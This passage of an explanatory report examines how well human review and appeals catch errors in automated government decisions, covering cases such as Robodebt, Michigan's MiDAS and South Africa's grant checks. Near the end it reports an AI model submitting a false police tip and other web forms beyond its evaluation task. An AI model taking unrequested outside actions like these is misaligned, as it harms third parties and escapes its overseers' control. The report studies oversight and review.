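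The court sent back most of the board decisions that veterans appealed, which seems inconsistent with accuracy above 90%. Veterans and their lawyers choose which decisions to appeal, and this selection explains part of the gap. But it can't explain why reviewed drafts did no better than unreviewed ones, since it applied to both groups.

Even a stricter programme might have changed the court's figures only slightly. If reviewers object to 5 drafts in every 100 and the judge corrects all 5, the other 95 go out unchanged. To reduce remands noticeably, the reviewers would have had to object much more often, which would have lowered the board's published accuracy.

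The unemployment audits are less exposed to this problem because their investigators gather new facts, and because a federal department sets the method and publishes the results. They are still somewhat exposed, since the investigators work for the states whose decisions they check. A company that audits its own AI system has the same conflict of interest, especially if it promises customers or a regulator a particular accuracy rate.

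The board had an easy way to test its reviewers. The court eventually ruled on some of the drafts the reviewers had passed, and it gave reasons for each remand. By comparing those reasons with the reviewers' notes, the board could have learned which mistakes the reviewers kept missing.

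## Studies of mandatory human review

Under mandatory review, the number of mistakes corrected depends on the reviewers' catch rate, which is the share of the software's mistakes that they notice and correct. At the veterans' board, lawyers read draft decisions, but their review did not appreciably reduce the number that a court sent back. This suggests that trained people can read a whole file and still change very little.

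One common explanation is automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine despite contrary evidence. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, describe two forms. In an omission error, a person fails to act because the software raised no alert. For example, a benefits clerk might overlook a forged payslip because the fraud software gave the claim a low score. In a commission error, a person acts on a wrong recommendation. The clerk might stop a genuine claim because it scored high, even though the file contains good payslips.

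Expertise does not reliably protect reviewers from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. The EDPS cites a 2023 experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, their accuracy fell significantly, even though the images gave them the evidence they needed. Experienced radiologists were susceptible too.

People can also trust software too little. Researchers call this algorithm aversion, and it often starts after someone sees the software make a mistake. A reviewer who distrusts the software catches more of its errors but also overturns more of its correct decisions.

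### A hotline that displayed the wrong scores

In August 2016 Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, gave its child-welfare hotline staff a statistical tool to help them decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. The tool used records such as earlier contact with welfare services and the courts to score, from 1 to 20, the risk that a child would later be removed from home or reported again. If the score for removal reached 18, the screen displayed the label "mandatory screen-in", and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to close the case without an investigation.

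The county later discovered that some database queries had been returning zero when the real figure was higher, so the screen had shown wrong scores for some families. Most of the wrong scores were close to the correct ones, but some were far off. De-Arteaga and colleagues calculated the correct scores and compared them with the workers' decisions in 11,802 cases where they had discretion.

| Cases | Share the workers sent for investigation |
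|---|---|
| Labelled mandatory | 66% |
| Labelled mandatory by mistake | 57% |
| Displayed score of 11 to 15, correct score higher | Almost 60% |
| Displayed score of 11 to 15, correct score the same or lower | About 30% |

Workers overrode the mandatory label in 34% of the cases that carried it, and in 43% of those labeled by mistake. They investigated 71% of the cases that a correct calculation would have labeled mandatory, up from 58% before the tool was introduced, so they were not simply ignoring it.

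The 43% is not a catch rate, because the study compares each displayed score with the score the model would have produced from correct inputs, and the model itself could be wrong about a family. A case with a correctly calculated score just below the threshold might still have deserved an investigation. Workers also rejected the label fairly often when it was right, so only part of the 43% reflects their noticing an error.

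The evidence is stronger for scores that were too low. Hotline staff sent cases that should have carried the mandatory label for investigation at about the same rate whatever score the screen displayed, even when the displayed risk of removal was more than 12 points too low. When social workers visited families with displayed scores of 11 to 15, they opened a case for more than half of those whose score was an underestimate, compared with 15% of the others. The hotline staff had evidently picked out families who needed help.

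Review on request would have missed most of these mistakes. A low score for a child in danger leads to a failure to act, and neither the child nor an abusive parent is likely to appeal. The mistake would have been caught only if someone had called the hotline again. Workers were less help to families whose scores were too high, since they investigated these families noticeably less often only when the scores were in the top range.

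Workers at the hotline were unusually well placed to catch this kind of fault. The zeros corrupted the score, but workers could still look up the correct records in the county's own system. If the records themselves had been wrong, a careful worker might have found nothing to contradict the score. The staff had also learned the job before the tool existed, and De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people hired later would do as well.

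### Green's argument against relying on reviewers

Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, surveyed 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents and concluded that they depend on abilities people mostly lack. Some restrict decisions made solely by software. Others require that a person be free to override the software, or that the oversight be "meaningful", which usually means the reviewer understands the system and weighs other information too.

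Green argues that these forms of mandatory review all fail in practice. A person with only a nominal role can satisfy a ban on solely automated decisions. Letting people override the system does not help if they do so in the wrong cases. Explanations have tended to make people trust a recommendation more even when it was wrong, and automation bias has persisted after training and explicit instructions to check.

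The examples include people trusting an algorithm too much and people overriding it when they shouldn't have. Police officers in London judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. Judges in several US jurisdictions often detained people whom risk tools had recommended for release. They also tended to be harsher towards Black defendants than towards white defendants with the same score. Green acknowledges the hotline result but cites a larger number of less encouraging studies.

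Even a low rate of bad overrides can undermine mandatory review, because reviewers usually see far more correct decisions than wrong ones. Suppose the bicycle marketplace makes its staff check all 1,000 suspensions each month. They catch half of the mistaken ones, but they also reinstate a tenth of the fraudsters.

| Mistaken suspensions | Honest sellers reinstated | Fraudsters reinstated | Wrong decisions after review |
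|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 100 | 80 | 180 |
| 50 | 25 | 95 | 120 |

With 200 mistakes to find, the staff reduce the total slightly. If better software cuts the mistakes to 50, the same staff with the same skill more than double them. In general, review reduces the number of wrong decisions only if

c × e > f × (1 − e)

where e is the share of decisions that are wrong, c is the catch rate and f is the share of correct decisions that reviewers wrongly change. When a fifth of decisions are wrong, c must be more than four times f. When a twentieth are wrong, it must be more than 19 times f. An organisation might still accept this trade if wrongly suspending an honest seller does much more harm than letting a thief back in, but it should know that it is making one.

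Green's second, political objection is that requiring a person to make the final decision reassures the public that a faulty system is safe to use, and shifts blame for its failures from the managers who bought it to a clerk. Green proposes that before adopting an algorithm, agencies publish evidence that people can oversee it as planned, and then get the public's approval for the plan. Green thinks officials should improve or stop using a system that they trust only when staff constantly override it.

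Green's argument is persuasive against assuming that review works, but weaker as a case that review cannot work. Many of Green's examples involve predictions, such as whether a defendant will return for trial, and nobody can check a prediction when it is made. It is easier for a reviewer to judge whether a photograph shows a cake or a weapon. De-Arteaga and colleagues similarly distinguish predicting behaviour from diagnosing something that a person could in principle know.

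Both works also concern technology that is now outdated. The hotline's tool displayed only a number, whereas a current language model can write a fluent paragraph defending its recommendation. The older findings on explanations give some reason to fear that such a defence makes wrong recommendations harder to reject, but neither work measured a catch rate for these systems.

### Polish job centres

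From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used a computer program to sort unemployed people into three groups, called profiles, according to their supposed employment potential. About a third were placed in the third profile, which excluded them from most training and job programmes. A counsellor interviewed each person and could change the program's choice. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska report in *Changing social citizenship through information technology* that counsellors did so in 0.58% of cases, according to a 2015 labour ministry count. They also report that 49.3% of counsellors had changed a profile at least once, so about half knew how to do it but rarely did.

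Counsellors could accept the program's profile without further action, but to change it they had to type a justification, which the ministry could inspect. A green warning on the screen also said that the system recorded all changes. Counsellors had little time to form their own view. In 2014 there were on average 234 unemployed people for each counsellor, and in December of that year the average profiling interview took 5.2 minutes, or about 20 seconds for each question the counsellor had to ask.

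The 0.58% should not be attributed to automation bias alone. A counsellor may see that a profile is wrong but leave it because correcting it takes ten minutes she does not have and might bring a query from the ministry. Training her to be more sceptical of software would not address either reason. *How Context Matters*, a study of the same program, notes that earlier research concentrated on the limits of human thinking. It finds that policy, organisation, professional norms and technology also affect how far front-line staff supervise a system.

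The figure also leaves out much of the human influence. The program scored 24 answers, eight taken from existing records and sixteen entered by the counsellor. The list of obstacles to finding work did not include homelessness, so one counsellor ticked "too much competition" for people without an address. Another approach was to make sure homeless people ended up in the third profile, whatever the scoring produced. GISWatch's *Algorithms deciding the future of social rights* (2019) reports that some staff adjusted profiles to suit the unemployed person's wishes, while many others left the final decision to the computer.

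Some counsellors probably corrected or manipulated the program's results by choosing different answers, which the log of changed profiles did not record. This was a poor substitute for review, because unemployed people could not see which answers the counsellor had ticked or appeal against the result, and some did not know they had a profile. In an official evaluation, 44% of job-centre staff called the tool useless in their everyday work. They were judging its usefulness, not its accuracy, but their answer gives little reason to think they left 99% of profiles unchanged because they thought highly of the tool. The government dropped the system a year after Poland's Constitutional Court ruled against the law behind it.

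### The Home Office's recommendation tool

The UK Home Office's Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) tool has a similar imbalance. It searches immigration records and recommends what officials should do next. The Home Office described it to the ICO as a set of business rules that include or exclude records according to fixed conditions, so it is closer to a filter than to a modern AI model. Its recommendations inform decisions on matters such as detention and removal, according to Privacy International's *PI alerts regulator about the use of algorithms by the UK Government*.

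The campaign group Privacy International spent a year obtaining documents about IPIC through freedom of information requests. Its *Automating the hostile environment* reports that officials must give an explanation when they reject a recommendation but not when they accept one. They also have longer to change a rejection than an acceptance. An official who accepts a recommendation in a hurry and has doubts the next week may therefore find it harder to reverse the decision than one who rejected a recommendation out of too much caution.

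According to Eastern Eye, the government responded that an official reviews every recommendation. Neither this response nor the campaigners' evidence establishes what share of wrong recommendations officials catch. A screen that favours acceptance is a good reason to suspect that officials approve recommendations too readily, and Poland shows what can happen under such a design. To measure how many wrong recommendations officials accept, an independent team could draw a few hundred accepted recommendations at random and decide them again from the original records.

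The people affected can do little to fill the gap, because the Home Office does not tell them that an algorithm played a part. A man whose record shows the wrong immigration status could contest a bail decision without learning that the same error would keep causing the tool to flag him. In August 2025 Privacy International complained to the ICO about IPIC and a second tool, used in electronic monitoring. Its *Complaint against the UK’s automated recommendation tools in immigration operations* alleges that human review is so limited that some decisions may legally be solely automated.

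### Canadian visas and the approvals nobody checks

In Canada's immigration system, software can approve parts of an application, or occasionally all of it, but only an officer can refuse one. *AI and Automation for Immigration Decisions* (2026), a briefing note from the federal immigration department (IRCC), states that none of the department's automated systems can refuse an application or recommend a refusal.

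For a visitor visa, a model built partly from past data picks out routine applications and approves their eligibility, meaning that the applicant meets the conditions for a visit. An officer then checks admissibility, which includes security and criminal records, and makes the final decision. IRCC began using such models in 2018 for applications from China and India and extended them to all other countries in January 2022. IRCC's *Uses of technology across the department* lists two programmes in which software gives some applications final approval without an officer: electronic travel authorisations (a lighter permission for visitors who do not need a visa) and a temporary scheme for people leaving Ukraine.

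This is a humane way to divide the work, since a person decides every refusal. But it removes mandatory review from approvals, and review on request cannot catch the wrongful ones. If the software wrongly approves a travel authorisation, no officer looks at the application, because the rules send officers only the cases the software did not approve. The traveller does not appeal, because he got what he wanted, and nobody else knows there was a decision to flag.

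Visitor visas have a partial safeguard, since an officer still handles the file and might notice a problem with the approved part. Reviewers from Canada's foreign ministry doubted that this would be enough in a related case, a rule-based tool for young people's work permits. IRCC's *Peer Review of the International Experience Canada Work Permit Eligibility Model* records their warning that officers might apply the remaining checks less strictly to an application the software had already approved. IRCC replied that its user manual leaves out the tool's rules. This may keep officers from adopting those rules as their own, but they could still be reassured by seeing the approval.

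The department's better answer is random sampling. Twice a week, staff draw a random sample of work permit applications and assess them in full by hand. For visitor visas, IRCC's *Advanced Data Analytics to Sort and Help Process Temporary Resident Visa Applications* (2022) says that a certain percentage of the applications the software would have approved go to an officer for full review instead. The department can use these samples to estimate how many approvals are wrong, but sampling will correct few of them. If 1% of 100,000 automatic approvals were wrong and officers fully reviewed a random 2% of the 100,000, they would see about 20 of the 1,000 mistakes. The department has a reason not to review every approval, since it says the system makes the eligibility assessment of simple files 87% faster.

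The split could also affect refusals. An officer who receives a file without an automatic approval may take that as a bad sign, although it might mean only that the applicant has never visited Canada before. The department trains officers not to draw this conclusion. It could test whether the training works by sending some officers a mixture of routine and non-routine files, without showing how the software sorted them, and comparing their refusal rates with the usual ones.

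Visa applicants are badly placed to raise problems with automated sorting themselves. New Canadian Media's *Canada says a human always decides your visa* reports that people who were refused or delayed often cannot tell whether it was used in their case.

### What makes reviewers better

The simplest improvement is to give reviewers more time. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research in which time pressure and complicated tasks made people rely more on automated advice, and the Polish interviews are an extreme case of both. But more time helps only if reviewers can use it to check the decision. Incomplete wage records were behind many wrongful US unemployment refusals, and a second clerk could have studied those records for hours without finding the mistake.

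Independent evidence therefore probably matters more. It is the most plausible reason for the good result at the hotline, where staff had the call itself and could open the original records behind the score. De-Arteaga and colleagues based this judgement on the setting and on conversations with the county's staff, since they could not vary the conditions to test it. A reviewer who sees only the facts the software used can check its reasoning but cannot check whether those facts are correct.

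In the evidence Green collects, explanations did not help people use predictions better, and more transparent models made errors harder to spot. Laws in Colorado and elsewhere still rely on explanations, which look like an easy alternative. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that listing the score's inputs at the hotline might have revealed the false zeros, or might have persuaded workers that they no longer needed to open the records.

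The EDPS recommends training reviewers and showing them the system's confidence in each output. Both measures are sensible but insufficient. In the studies Green cites, people still showed automation bias after training, and the marketplace's software was highly confident in its decision about the grey mat.

A more demanding method is to have reviewers record their own judgement before they see the software's, so that they cannot copy it. Cases where the two disagree deserve a second look. The studies above support this method only indirectly. Hotline workers had learned to decide without a score, which may have built the same independence, and the radiologists made more errors when they saw a wrong suggestion. The drawback is that reviewers have to decide every case from scratch, which uses up most of the time the software saved. An organisation could instead ask for a first judgement in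 one case out of 20, chosen at random. If reviewers disagree with the software in, say, 12% of those cases but only 2% of the rest, they are probably deferring to it.

Planted errors can measure a catch rate directly. The marketplace's managers might slip 100 invented suspensions into the month's queue, each with evidence in the file that the seller was honest. If the staff reinstate 60 of these sellers, their catch rate is about 60%, give or take ten percentage points. If they also correctly reinstated 120 real sellers that month, there were probably about 200 real mistakes. As with capture–recapture, the staff will look better at finding subtle mistakes than they are, in this case because managers tend to invent obvious ones.

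The hotline's fault was in effect an accidental planted-error test. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that running it on purpose would have been unethical, because a wrong score could leave a real child in danger. A deliberate test needs invented cases, or a barrier that stops the planted decision before it takes effect. Staff should also know that such tests happen, both because this is fairer to them and because it gives them a reason to keep looking when real errors are rare.

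Organisations can change which decisions reviewers have to justify with very little effort. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a finding that people rely less blindly on automation when they have to answer for their decisions. Polish counsellors and Home Office officials had to justify disagreeing with the system. Dropping that requirement would weaken the log of overrides that the ICO expects. Asking for an equally short reason for a random selection of acceptances would keep the log and remove much of the penalty for disagreeing.

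### A reviewer with an argument and a reviewer with a file

Reviewers who handle appeals have an advantage because appeals contain a much higher proportion of mistakes than the full set of decisions, so overruling the software is right more often. The marketplace staff catch half of the mistaken suspensions and wrongly reinstate a tenth of the fraudsters. When they check all 1,000 suspensions, 200 of which are mistaken, they reinstate 100 honest sellers and 80 fraudsters. When they check only 50 appeals, 40 of them from honest sellers, the same staff with the same skill reinstate 20 honest sellers and one fraudster. But checking only appeals leaves 180 honest sellers suspended, compared with 100 when they check every suspension.

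The appellant's argument should then raise the catch rate itself. An appellant who writes "I bought that mat at a shop in the high street, and here is the receipt" shows the reviewer where to look and supplies a fact that was not in the file. The rise in changed PIP awards after DWP began asking claimants for more evidence suggests that new evidence matters, though a claimant's evidence can be wrong or one-sided.

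Green claims that human intervention on request is unlikely to produce better decisions, based on studies of people who judged an algorithm's output, mostly without anyone arguing the other side. The best reply is that an appeal can give the reviewer new information. Where the platform does not let users add an explanation, as the European Commission provisionally found at Meta, the reviewer has only the original file and Green's pessimism applies in full.

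The arguments people make in their appeals can also mislead reviewers. Fraudsters write persuasive letters, and articulate people write better ones than people who are ill or writing in a second language. A reviewer who knows that most appeals succeed may stop reading them, as Schwartz feared judges would. A reviewer who reviews every file at least gives the same attention to people who cannot argue their own case.

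Mandatory review can gain part of the advantage of review on request if the organisation warns people of a likely adverse decision and invites them to reply before anyone confirms it. The marketplace could test how much the reply contributes by giving the same contested cases to two reviewers, one with the seller's statement and one without, and having a third person investigate the cases on which they disagree.

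## Inquiries into errors that appeals did not stop

Sometimes one fault in a system harms thousands of people, a few of them appeal and win, and the fault stays in place for everyone else. Court judgments, audits and public inquiries describe several such cases in welfare and immigration.

These cases drew attention because so much went wrong. Faults that come to light in the first few appeals do not lead to royal commissions, so these cases can show how an error survives appeals but not how often that happens.

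### Robodebt

In 2015 the Australian government began a scheme, later nicknamed Robodebt, to recover supposed welfare overpayments going back to the 2010–11 financial year. An official inquiry, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, reported in July 2023.

The scheme relied on a calculation called income averaging. Software took a person's annual income from tax records, spread it evenly over the year's 26 fortnights, and compared the result with the earnings the person had reported each fortnight while claiming. Suppose a man earned $13,000 in the first half of a year, then lost his job and claimed benefits for the second half. He truthfully reported no earnings in those 13 fortnights. The software would count $500 of income in every fortnight, so he would appear to have hidden $6,500 and to owe money back.

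The scheme used arithmetic rather than AI, and it made the same mistake for everyone with uneven earnings. Anyone who disputed a debt had to find payslips to disprove it, sometimes from a job that had ended six years earlier. The New Daily (2023) reports that the scheme wrongly recovered more than $750 million from 381,000 people.

Some of them appealed to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, an independent body that could replace the department's decision with its own. In 2016 the tribunal began to question the legal basis for averaging. On 8 March 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal, issued the first of five decisions explaining why the debts were unlawful. At least 424 tribunal cases dealt with averaging, according to a minister's remarks in the Australian Department of Social Services' *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*. That is about one case for every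 900 people who paid.

The Department of Human Services could have appealed against Carney's rulings if it thought they were wrong. Instead, it accepted each ruling in the individual case and went on using the same averaging formula on everyone else. The commission found that the department "felt free to reject the reasoning in those decisions", according to The Canberra Times. An appeal would have gone to the tribunal's second tier, where the case would have become public, so not appealing kept the rulings out of public view.

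The rulings did not circulate widely inside the department either. The manager of its appeals branch told the commission that she had not read one of the key decisions, or legal advice from 2014 that averaging would be unlawful. She said her branch of 400 people could not read all 13,000 decisions the tribunal made each year. That is about 33 decisions per person, or fewer than one a week. Even if most of the branch had other work, a small team could have looked for rulings that rejected the method itself rather than one person's figures.

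An individual challenge eventually ended the scheme, but only in a court whose decisions were public. In 2019 Madeleine Masterton challenged her debt in the Federal Court. The department recalculated the debt as zero, which left the court with little to decide. It also dropped most of its claim against a second woman, Deanna Amato. But it had already taken her tax refund, and her lawyers continued the case by seeking interest on that money. In November 2019 the government conceded that its demand against Amato had no proper legal basis.

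More than two and a half years had passed since Carney's first decision. The Australian Government later acknowledged that institutional checks should have stopped Robodebt long before the Federal Court found it unlawful. It accepted 56 of the commission's recommendations, in full or in principle. Several of the commission's proposals would make it harder for officials to ignore relevant tribunal decisions. In March 2026, Kate Chaney (2026), an Australian MP, was still calling for a law on how the public service uses automated decision-making.

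### South Africa's automated means test

Robodebt's appeals at least produced rulings that somebody could have acted on. In South Africa, appeals against refusals of the Social Relief of Distress grant mostly repeated the check that had caused the refusal.

The grant pays R370 a month, about US$23, to working-age adults with very little income, and about 8 million people receive it. People have to apply and appeal online. May (2026) describes the main check in *Digital Profiteers (Part One)*. The South African Social Security Agency (SASSA) sends the banks a file of names. The banks' software adds up the money that entered each person's account the previous month and reports whether the total exceeded R624. If it did, the person gets no grant that month.

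The total may be correct and still differ from the person's income, because it includes loans and money the person receives on behalf of a child. Buhle Sibya, who was unemployed and had a daughter, lost the grant in January 2023 because of R1,000 she had received towards her mother's burial.

A SASSA manager told May's fellow investigators that when someone complained about a bank result, SASSA's IT department used to pass the complaint to the bank's IT staff, who checked whether the program had made a mistake. These staff checked the addition, which was right for someone like Sibya. The mistake was counting burial money as income.

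#### What an appeal re-examined

Officially, an independent tribunal decided appeals, but the regulations barred appellants from submitting evidence they had not given in their application, and the application form had no place to explain a deposit. Howson, Baduza and colleagues (2025), in *Systemic exclusion from a South African social assistance transfer*, conclude that in practice an appeal only repeated the automated bank check. They work for the Institute for Economic Justice, which is suing the government over the grant, but the government conceded in court that the appeals process was too narrow.

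The bank check had once made appeals a real second review. At first SASSA compared applicants with government records of tax, unemployment insurance and other grants. The records were often out of date, and the manager admitted that "a lot of people got excluded that should not have been excluded". From August 2021 SASSA checked bank accounts when someone appealed, so the appeal used different evidence from the first decision. In 2022 it moved the bank check to the first stage, and appeals no longer considered anything new. From June to October that year, people lodged between 0.5 and 1.5 million appeals a month against refusals for having too much money, and all of them failed.

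In the 2023/24 financial year, 98% of 10 million appeals failed. The authorities presented this as an achievement and said most appellants now realised an appeal might not help them. But if the second check were bound to agree with the first, very few appeals would succeed however many refusals were wrong.

The appeals also covered only a small part of the refusals. SASSA decides each case again every month. It refused about 5.7 million of 14 million applications in March 2023, and about 8.5 million of 17.1 million in mid-2024. At those rates, it issues roughly 70 to 100 million refusals a year. The 10 million appeals equal 10–15% of that number, and the 200,000 successful appeals equal 0.2–0.3%.

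#### How many refusals were wrong

None of the available estimates gives an error rate for the present system. Howson and colleagues surveyed 900 people who had gone without the grant in at least one of three months, and judged that an average of 76% each month met the criteria. But all of the respondents lived below a poverty line, so they were more likely than others to qualify. A 2021 report suggested that the government was rejecting 4.5 million of 13 million eligible people, or 35%, but that was before SASSA checked every applicant's bank account. At a hearing in August 2026, the applicants' lawyer said that the databases might wrongly exclude as many as 33% (Roberts, 2026, *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal*), but this is a party's argument, not a finding by the court.

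Even if the error rate was much lower, with only one refusal in ten wrong, appeals corrected at most about 3% of the mistakes.

#### The judgment, and the appeal against it

The Gauteng High Court declared both the bank check and the database check invalid in *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development* (2025). Judge Leonard Twala held that "income" means money a person regularly receives from work, business or investments, so a one-off gift does not count. The court also struck down the online-only application and the ban on new evidence in appeals. It found that the government had kept using checks it knew were inaccurate in order to reduce the number of people it paid.

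The government argues that only an automated system can deal with 15 million people a month, that payments would stop if a court made it redesign the checks, and that the checks prevent fraud. The point about scale is serious, since SASSA could not interview every applicant, but reading appeals is a smaller job. If an official spent ten minutes on each of 10 million appeals a year, SASSA would need about 1,000 full-time staff. It would need more if more people appealed because appeals had started to work, and fewer if it let applicants label a deposit as a loan or a gift before it refused them.

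The Supreme Court of Appeal heard the government's challenge on 25 August 2026 and reserved judgment. *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant* (Damons, 2026) reports that the court had still not ruled three months later. The High Court's orders are suspended in the meantime, so SASSA can keep using the bank check. Its contracts with six banks run until July 2027 and extend the checks to other grants, including those for children and disabled people.

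The bank check is simple arithmetic, so the case is little evidence of how accurate AI is. Mark Gaffley, a legal scholar, argues in Wits University's *Governments shouldn't rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026) that AI systems that make such decisions could carry the same risks. That seems right for this fault, because a far more capable model would still have refused Sibya if its instructions defined every deposit as income.

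### Michigan's fraud findings

A later re-examination in Michigan gives a much better idea of how often the software was wrong. The state's unemployment agency used a system called MiDAS to decide who qualified for benefits and whether people already paid had committed fraud. Bridge Michigan reports that the state designed it to operate without human oversight. MiDAS flagged 53,633 cases as fraud between late 2013 and mid-2015, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016).

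In *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019), a federal appeals court summarised claimants' allegations about how this worked. When a worker's records did not match an employer's, MiDAS sent the worker a questionnaire, often to an online account the worker no longer used, and it could treat a missing reply as evidence of fraud. Someone who had found a job and stopped logging in could therefore be labelled a fraudster without knowing about the questionnaire.

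The agency went back over the fraud findings in stages, whether or not the person had appealed.

| Cases re-examined | Share of fraud findings reversed or judged wrong |
|---|---|
| Some of the findings made by the computer system, reviewed in 2016 | 93% |
| Cases reviewed by early May 2017, out of about 28,000 under review | 47.5% |

The first figure is for decisions that the computer made (Associated Press, 2017). The second comes from the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). Staff had probably taken some part in more of the cases in this later group. If so, their involvement was associated with far fewer mistakes. Nearly half of the accusations in the later group were still wrong.

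It is unclear how many of the accused had appealed. FOX 17 (2016), a local television station, reported that innocent people faced fines of tens of thousands of dollars, so they had a lot to gain by appealing. Shavell's model would predict that almost all of the wrongly accused appealed, but only if they could tell what was wrong with the decision. In April 2016 the state's Auditor General found that the agency needed to better explain why it was accusing people of fraud.

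Individual complaints helped expose the fault. In autumn 2015, after FOX 17 had spent a year reporting on people whom MiDAS had accused, the agency said that employees would start double-checking the system's findings. Accused workers also sued. Sander Levin, a member of Congress from Michigan, then called for a review of every automated finding because of the 93% figure. In August 2017 the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency announced in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) that it had finished its review and was refunding more than $20.8 million. By then some of the findings were almost four years old.

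Michigan could have discovered the problem in early 2014 by re-examining a random sample of the computer's findings. If the error rate was anywhere near 93%, 20 files would have been enough.

### The English-test cheating allegations

The Michigan agency could look up whether a person had reported their wages, but in a British case that relied on voice recognition, neither the government nor the accused could easily establish what had happened.

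In February 2014 the BBC broadcast secret filming of organised cheating at centres that ran an English test for people applying for visas. Educational Testing Service (ETS), the American company that owned the test, used voice-recognition software to search its recordings for people who had taken the speaking test for several candidates. Human review was mandatory where the software found a match. Two members of staff listened to the recordings, and both had to agree before ETS called a result invalid.

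ETS checked about 58,000 tests taken in the UK between 2011 and 2014. According to the National Audit Office's 2019 investigation, ETS classed 58% of them as invalid and another 39% as questionable, usually because the candidate had used a test centre with many invalid results. The Home Office cancelled or refused visas based on these results, although it did not have the expertise to check them itself.

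At first, many of the people accused could appeal only after leaving the country. In 2017 the Court of Appeal ruled in *Ahsan* that this was not an adequate remedy for people who needed to give evidence in person. By March 2019 people in these cases had brought about 12,500 appeals and won about 3,600. The number of wins doesn't show how many people were innocent, because some appellants won on human rights grounds and some innocent people may have lost for lack of proof.

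An accused student had to answer evidence that she could hardly test. She could show that she spoke good English, but a good speaker might still have paid someone to take the test, and few people keep proof of what they did on one afternoon several years earlier. In 2016 the Upper Tribunal, which hears appeals from the first immigration tribunal, found "multiple frailties" in the Home Office's general evidence but held that it was just enough to require an answer from the student. In 2022 the same tribunal considered further evidence and found it amply sufficient for that purpose.

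The size of the error therefore remains in dispute, unlike in the welfare cases. Cheating certainly took place on a large scale. But ETS called about 34,000 results invalid, so if only 1% of those findings were wrong, there would be about 340 false accusations. A judge hearing one of those cases would see a match that two listeners had confirmed, and would know that nearly all such matches are right. Greater overall accuracy makes it harder for the few people who are wrongly accused to persuade anyone.

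Appeals are a poor way to settle this question. Independent experts could have measured the method's error rate by testing it on recordings from candidates whose identity was certain, and judges could then have used the result in every case.

### The US student records

In the spring of 2025, lawsuits reversed an automated mistake within weeks. US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) ran the names of about 1.3 million foreign students through a national crime database. The search produced about 6,400 matches, a Department of Homeland Security official told a federal court that April. ICE then terminated thousands of records in SEVIS, the system that tracks whether foreign students follow the terms of their stay.

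A match meant only that a student's name appeared in police records, not that the student had been convicted of a serious crime. Some students had only a minor traffic offence or a charge that prosecutors had dropped. The government argued that terminating a record did not in itself end a student's right to be in the country, but universities told many students to stop working or studying.

Students filed more than 100 lawsuits, and judges in dozens of them ordered the government to restore records, at least temporarily. On 25 April the government told the courts that it would reactivate the records while it wrote a new policy. The reactivation also covered students who had not sued.

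In both Robodebt and this case, officials treated a computer match as proof and left the person to object. But the students could much more easily find out that others were affected. ICE terminated their records within a few weeks of each other, and university staff who logged in to SEVIS could see several at once. Robodebt's debts arrived one at a time over four years, and each looked like an individual dispute about old payslips. The students also had a strong reason to hire lawyers, because they stood to lose a degree and the right to stay. Judges gave public reasons, which lawyers in other states could quote the next day.

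Speed did not help everyone. Some students had already left the country by the time the government changed course.

### A false tip with nobody to complain

All of these systems harmed people who could at least try to object, but when an AI agent takes an action that nobody asked for, there may be no harmed person who could do so.

On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, a model made by the AI company Anthropic, filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The form falsely indicated that the sender might have information about one of the killings. Anderson (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* that Anthropic had set the model to invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. The model also submitted forms on another government website when it should have stopped before sending them.

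The tip was marked as spam. That was sensible, but it removed the best chance that somebody outside Anthropic would ask where the tip had come from. People also send false tips, so the police had no reason to think this one came from an AI model. The victim's family never saw the message, so they could not object to it. No customer had given the model a task, so no customer noticed that it had gone wrong.

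Philadelphia police learned of the false tip from Anthropic on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). The model had sent the form 81 days earlier. Two days after notifying the police, Anthropic described the incident in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, a report on its own investigation. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip unacceptable. Anthropic has since suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations.

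Review on request could hardly have found this error, because only the organisation running the model had a record of what the model did. Random sampling would also have been unreliable, since a reviewer who reads 1% of an agent's sessions has only a 1% chance of reading the one with the false tip.

A better approach for rare, serious actions is to select them for review by type. A company can have its software list every time a model submitted a form to an outside website, and have a person read the list. It can also require a person to approve each form before the model submits it, which is mandatory review for one kind of action. Both methods work only for actions that someone thought of in advance.

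### When one challenge exposed the fault

In the welfare and student cases, people who objected did help to expose the fault, though it took very different lengths of time.

| Case | Fault began | What exposed or stopped it | How long it took |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | 2015 | Amato's case in the Federal Court | About four years |
| Michigan | Late 2013 | News reports, lawsuits and an official re-examination | About two years until the agency promised staff checks |
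| South African grant | 2022, for the bank check on all applicants | A High Court case, now under appeal | More than four years so far |
| English tests | 2014 | Appeals and an audit raised doubts, but the number of mistakes is still in dispute | Unresolved |
| US student records | Spring 2025 | More than 100 lawsuits | A few weeks |
| False police tip | July 2026 | Anthropic's own investigation | 81 days until the police knew |

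Individual challenges can therefore be useful against a widespread fault. The South African judgment drew on the testimony of people like Sibya, one of 79 whose evidence was before the court. She knew what the money was for, whereas an auditor who checked only whether the banks had added up the deposits correctly would have passed her case.

Most of the challenges that exposed a fault took place outside the ordinary appeals process. They needed lawyers or campaigning organisations, and a court that could rule on the method itself. Carney's reasoning was correct in law, but it had little effect while his rulings were not public and the department could treat each one as the end of one person's case. Settling a case has the same drawback, because the person who complained gets everything she asked for but there is no ruling that would have helped the others.

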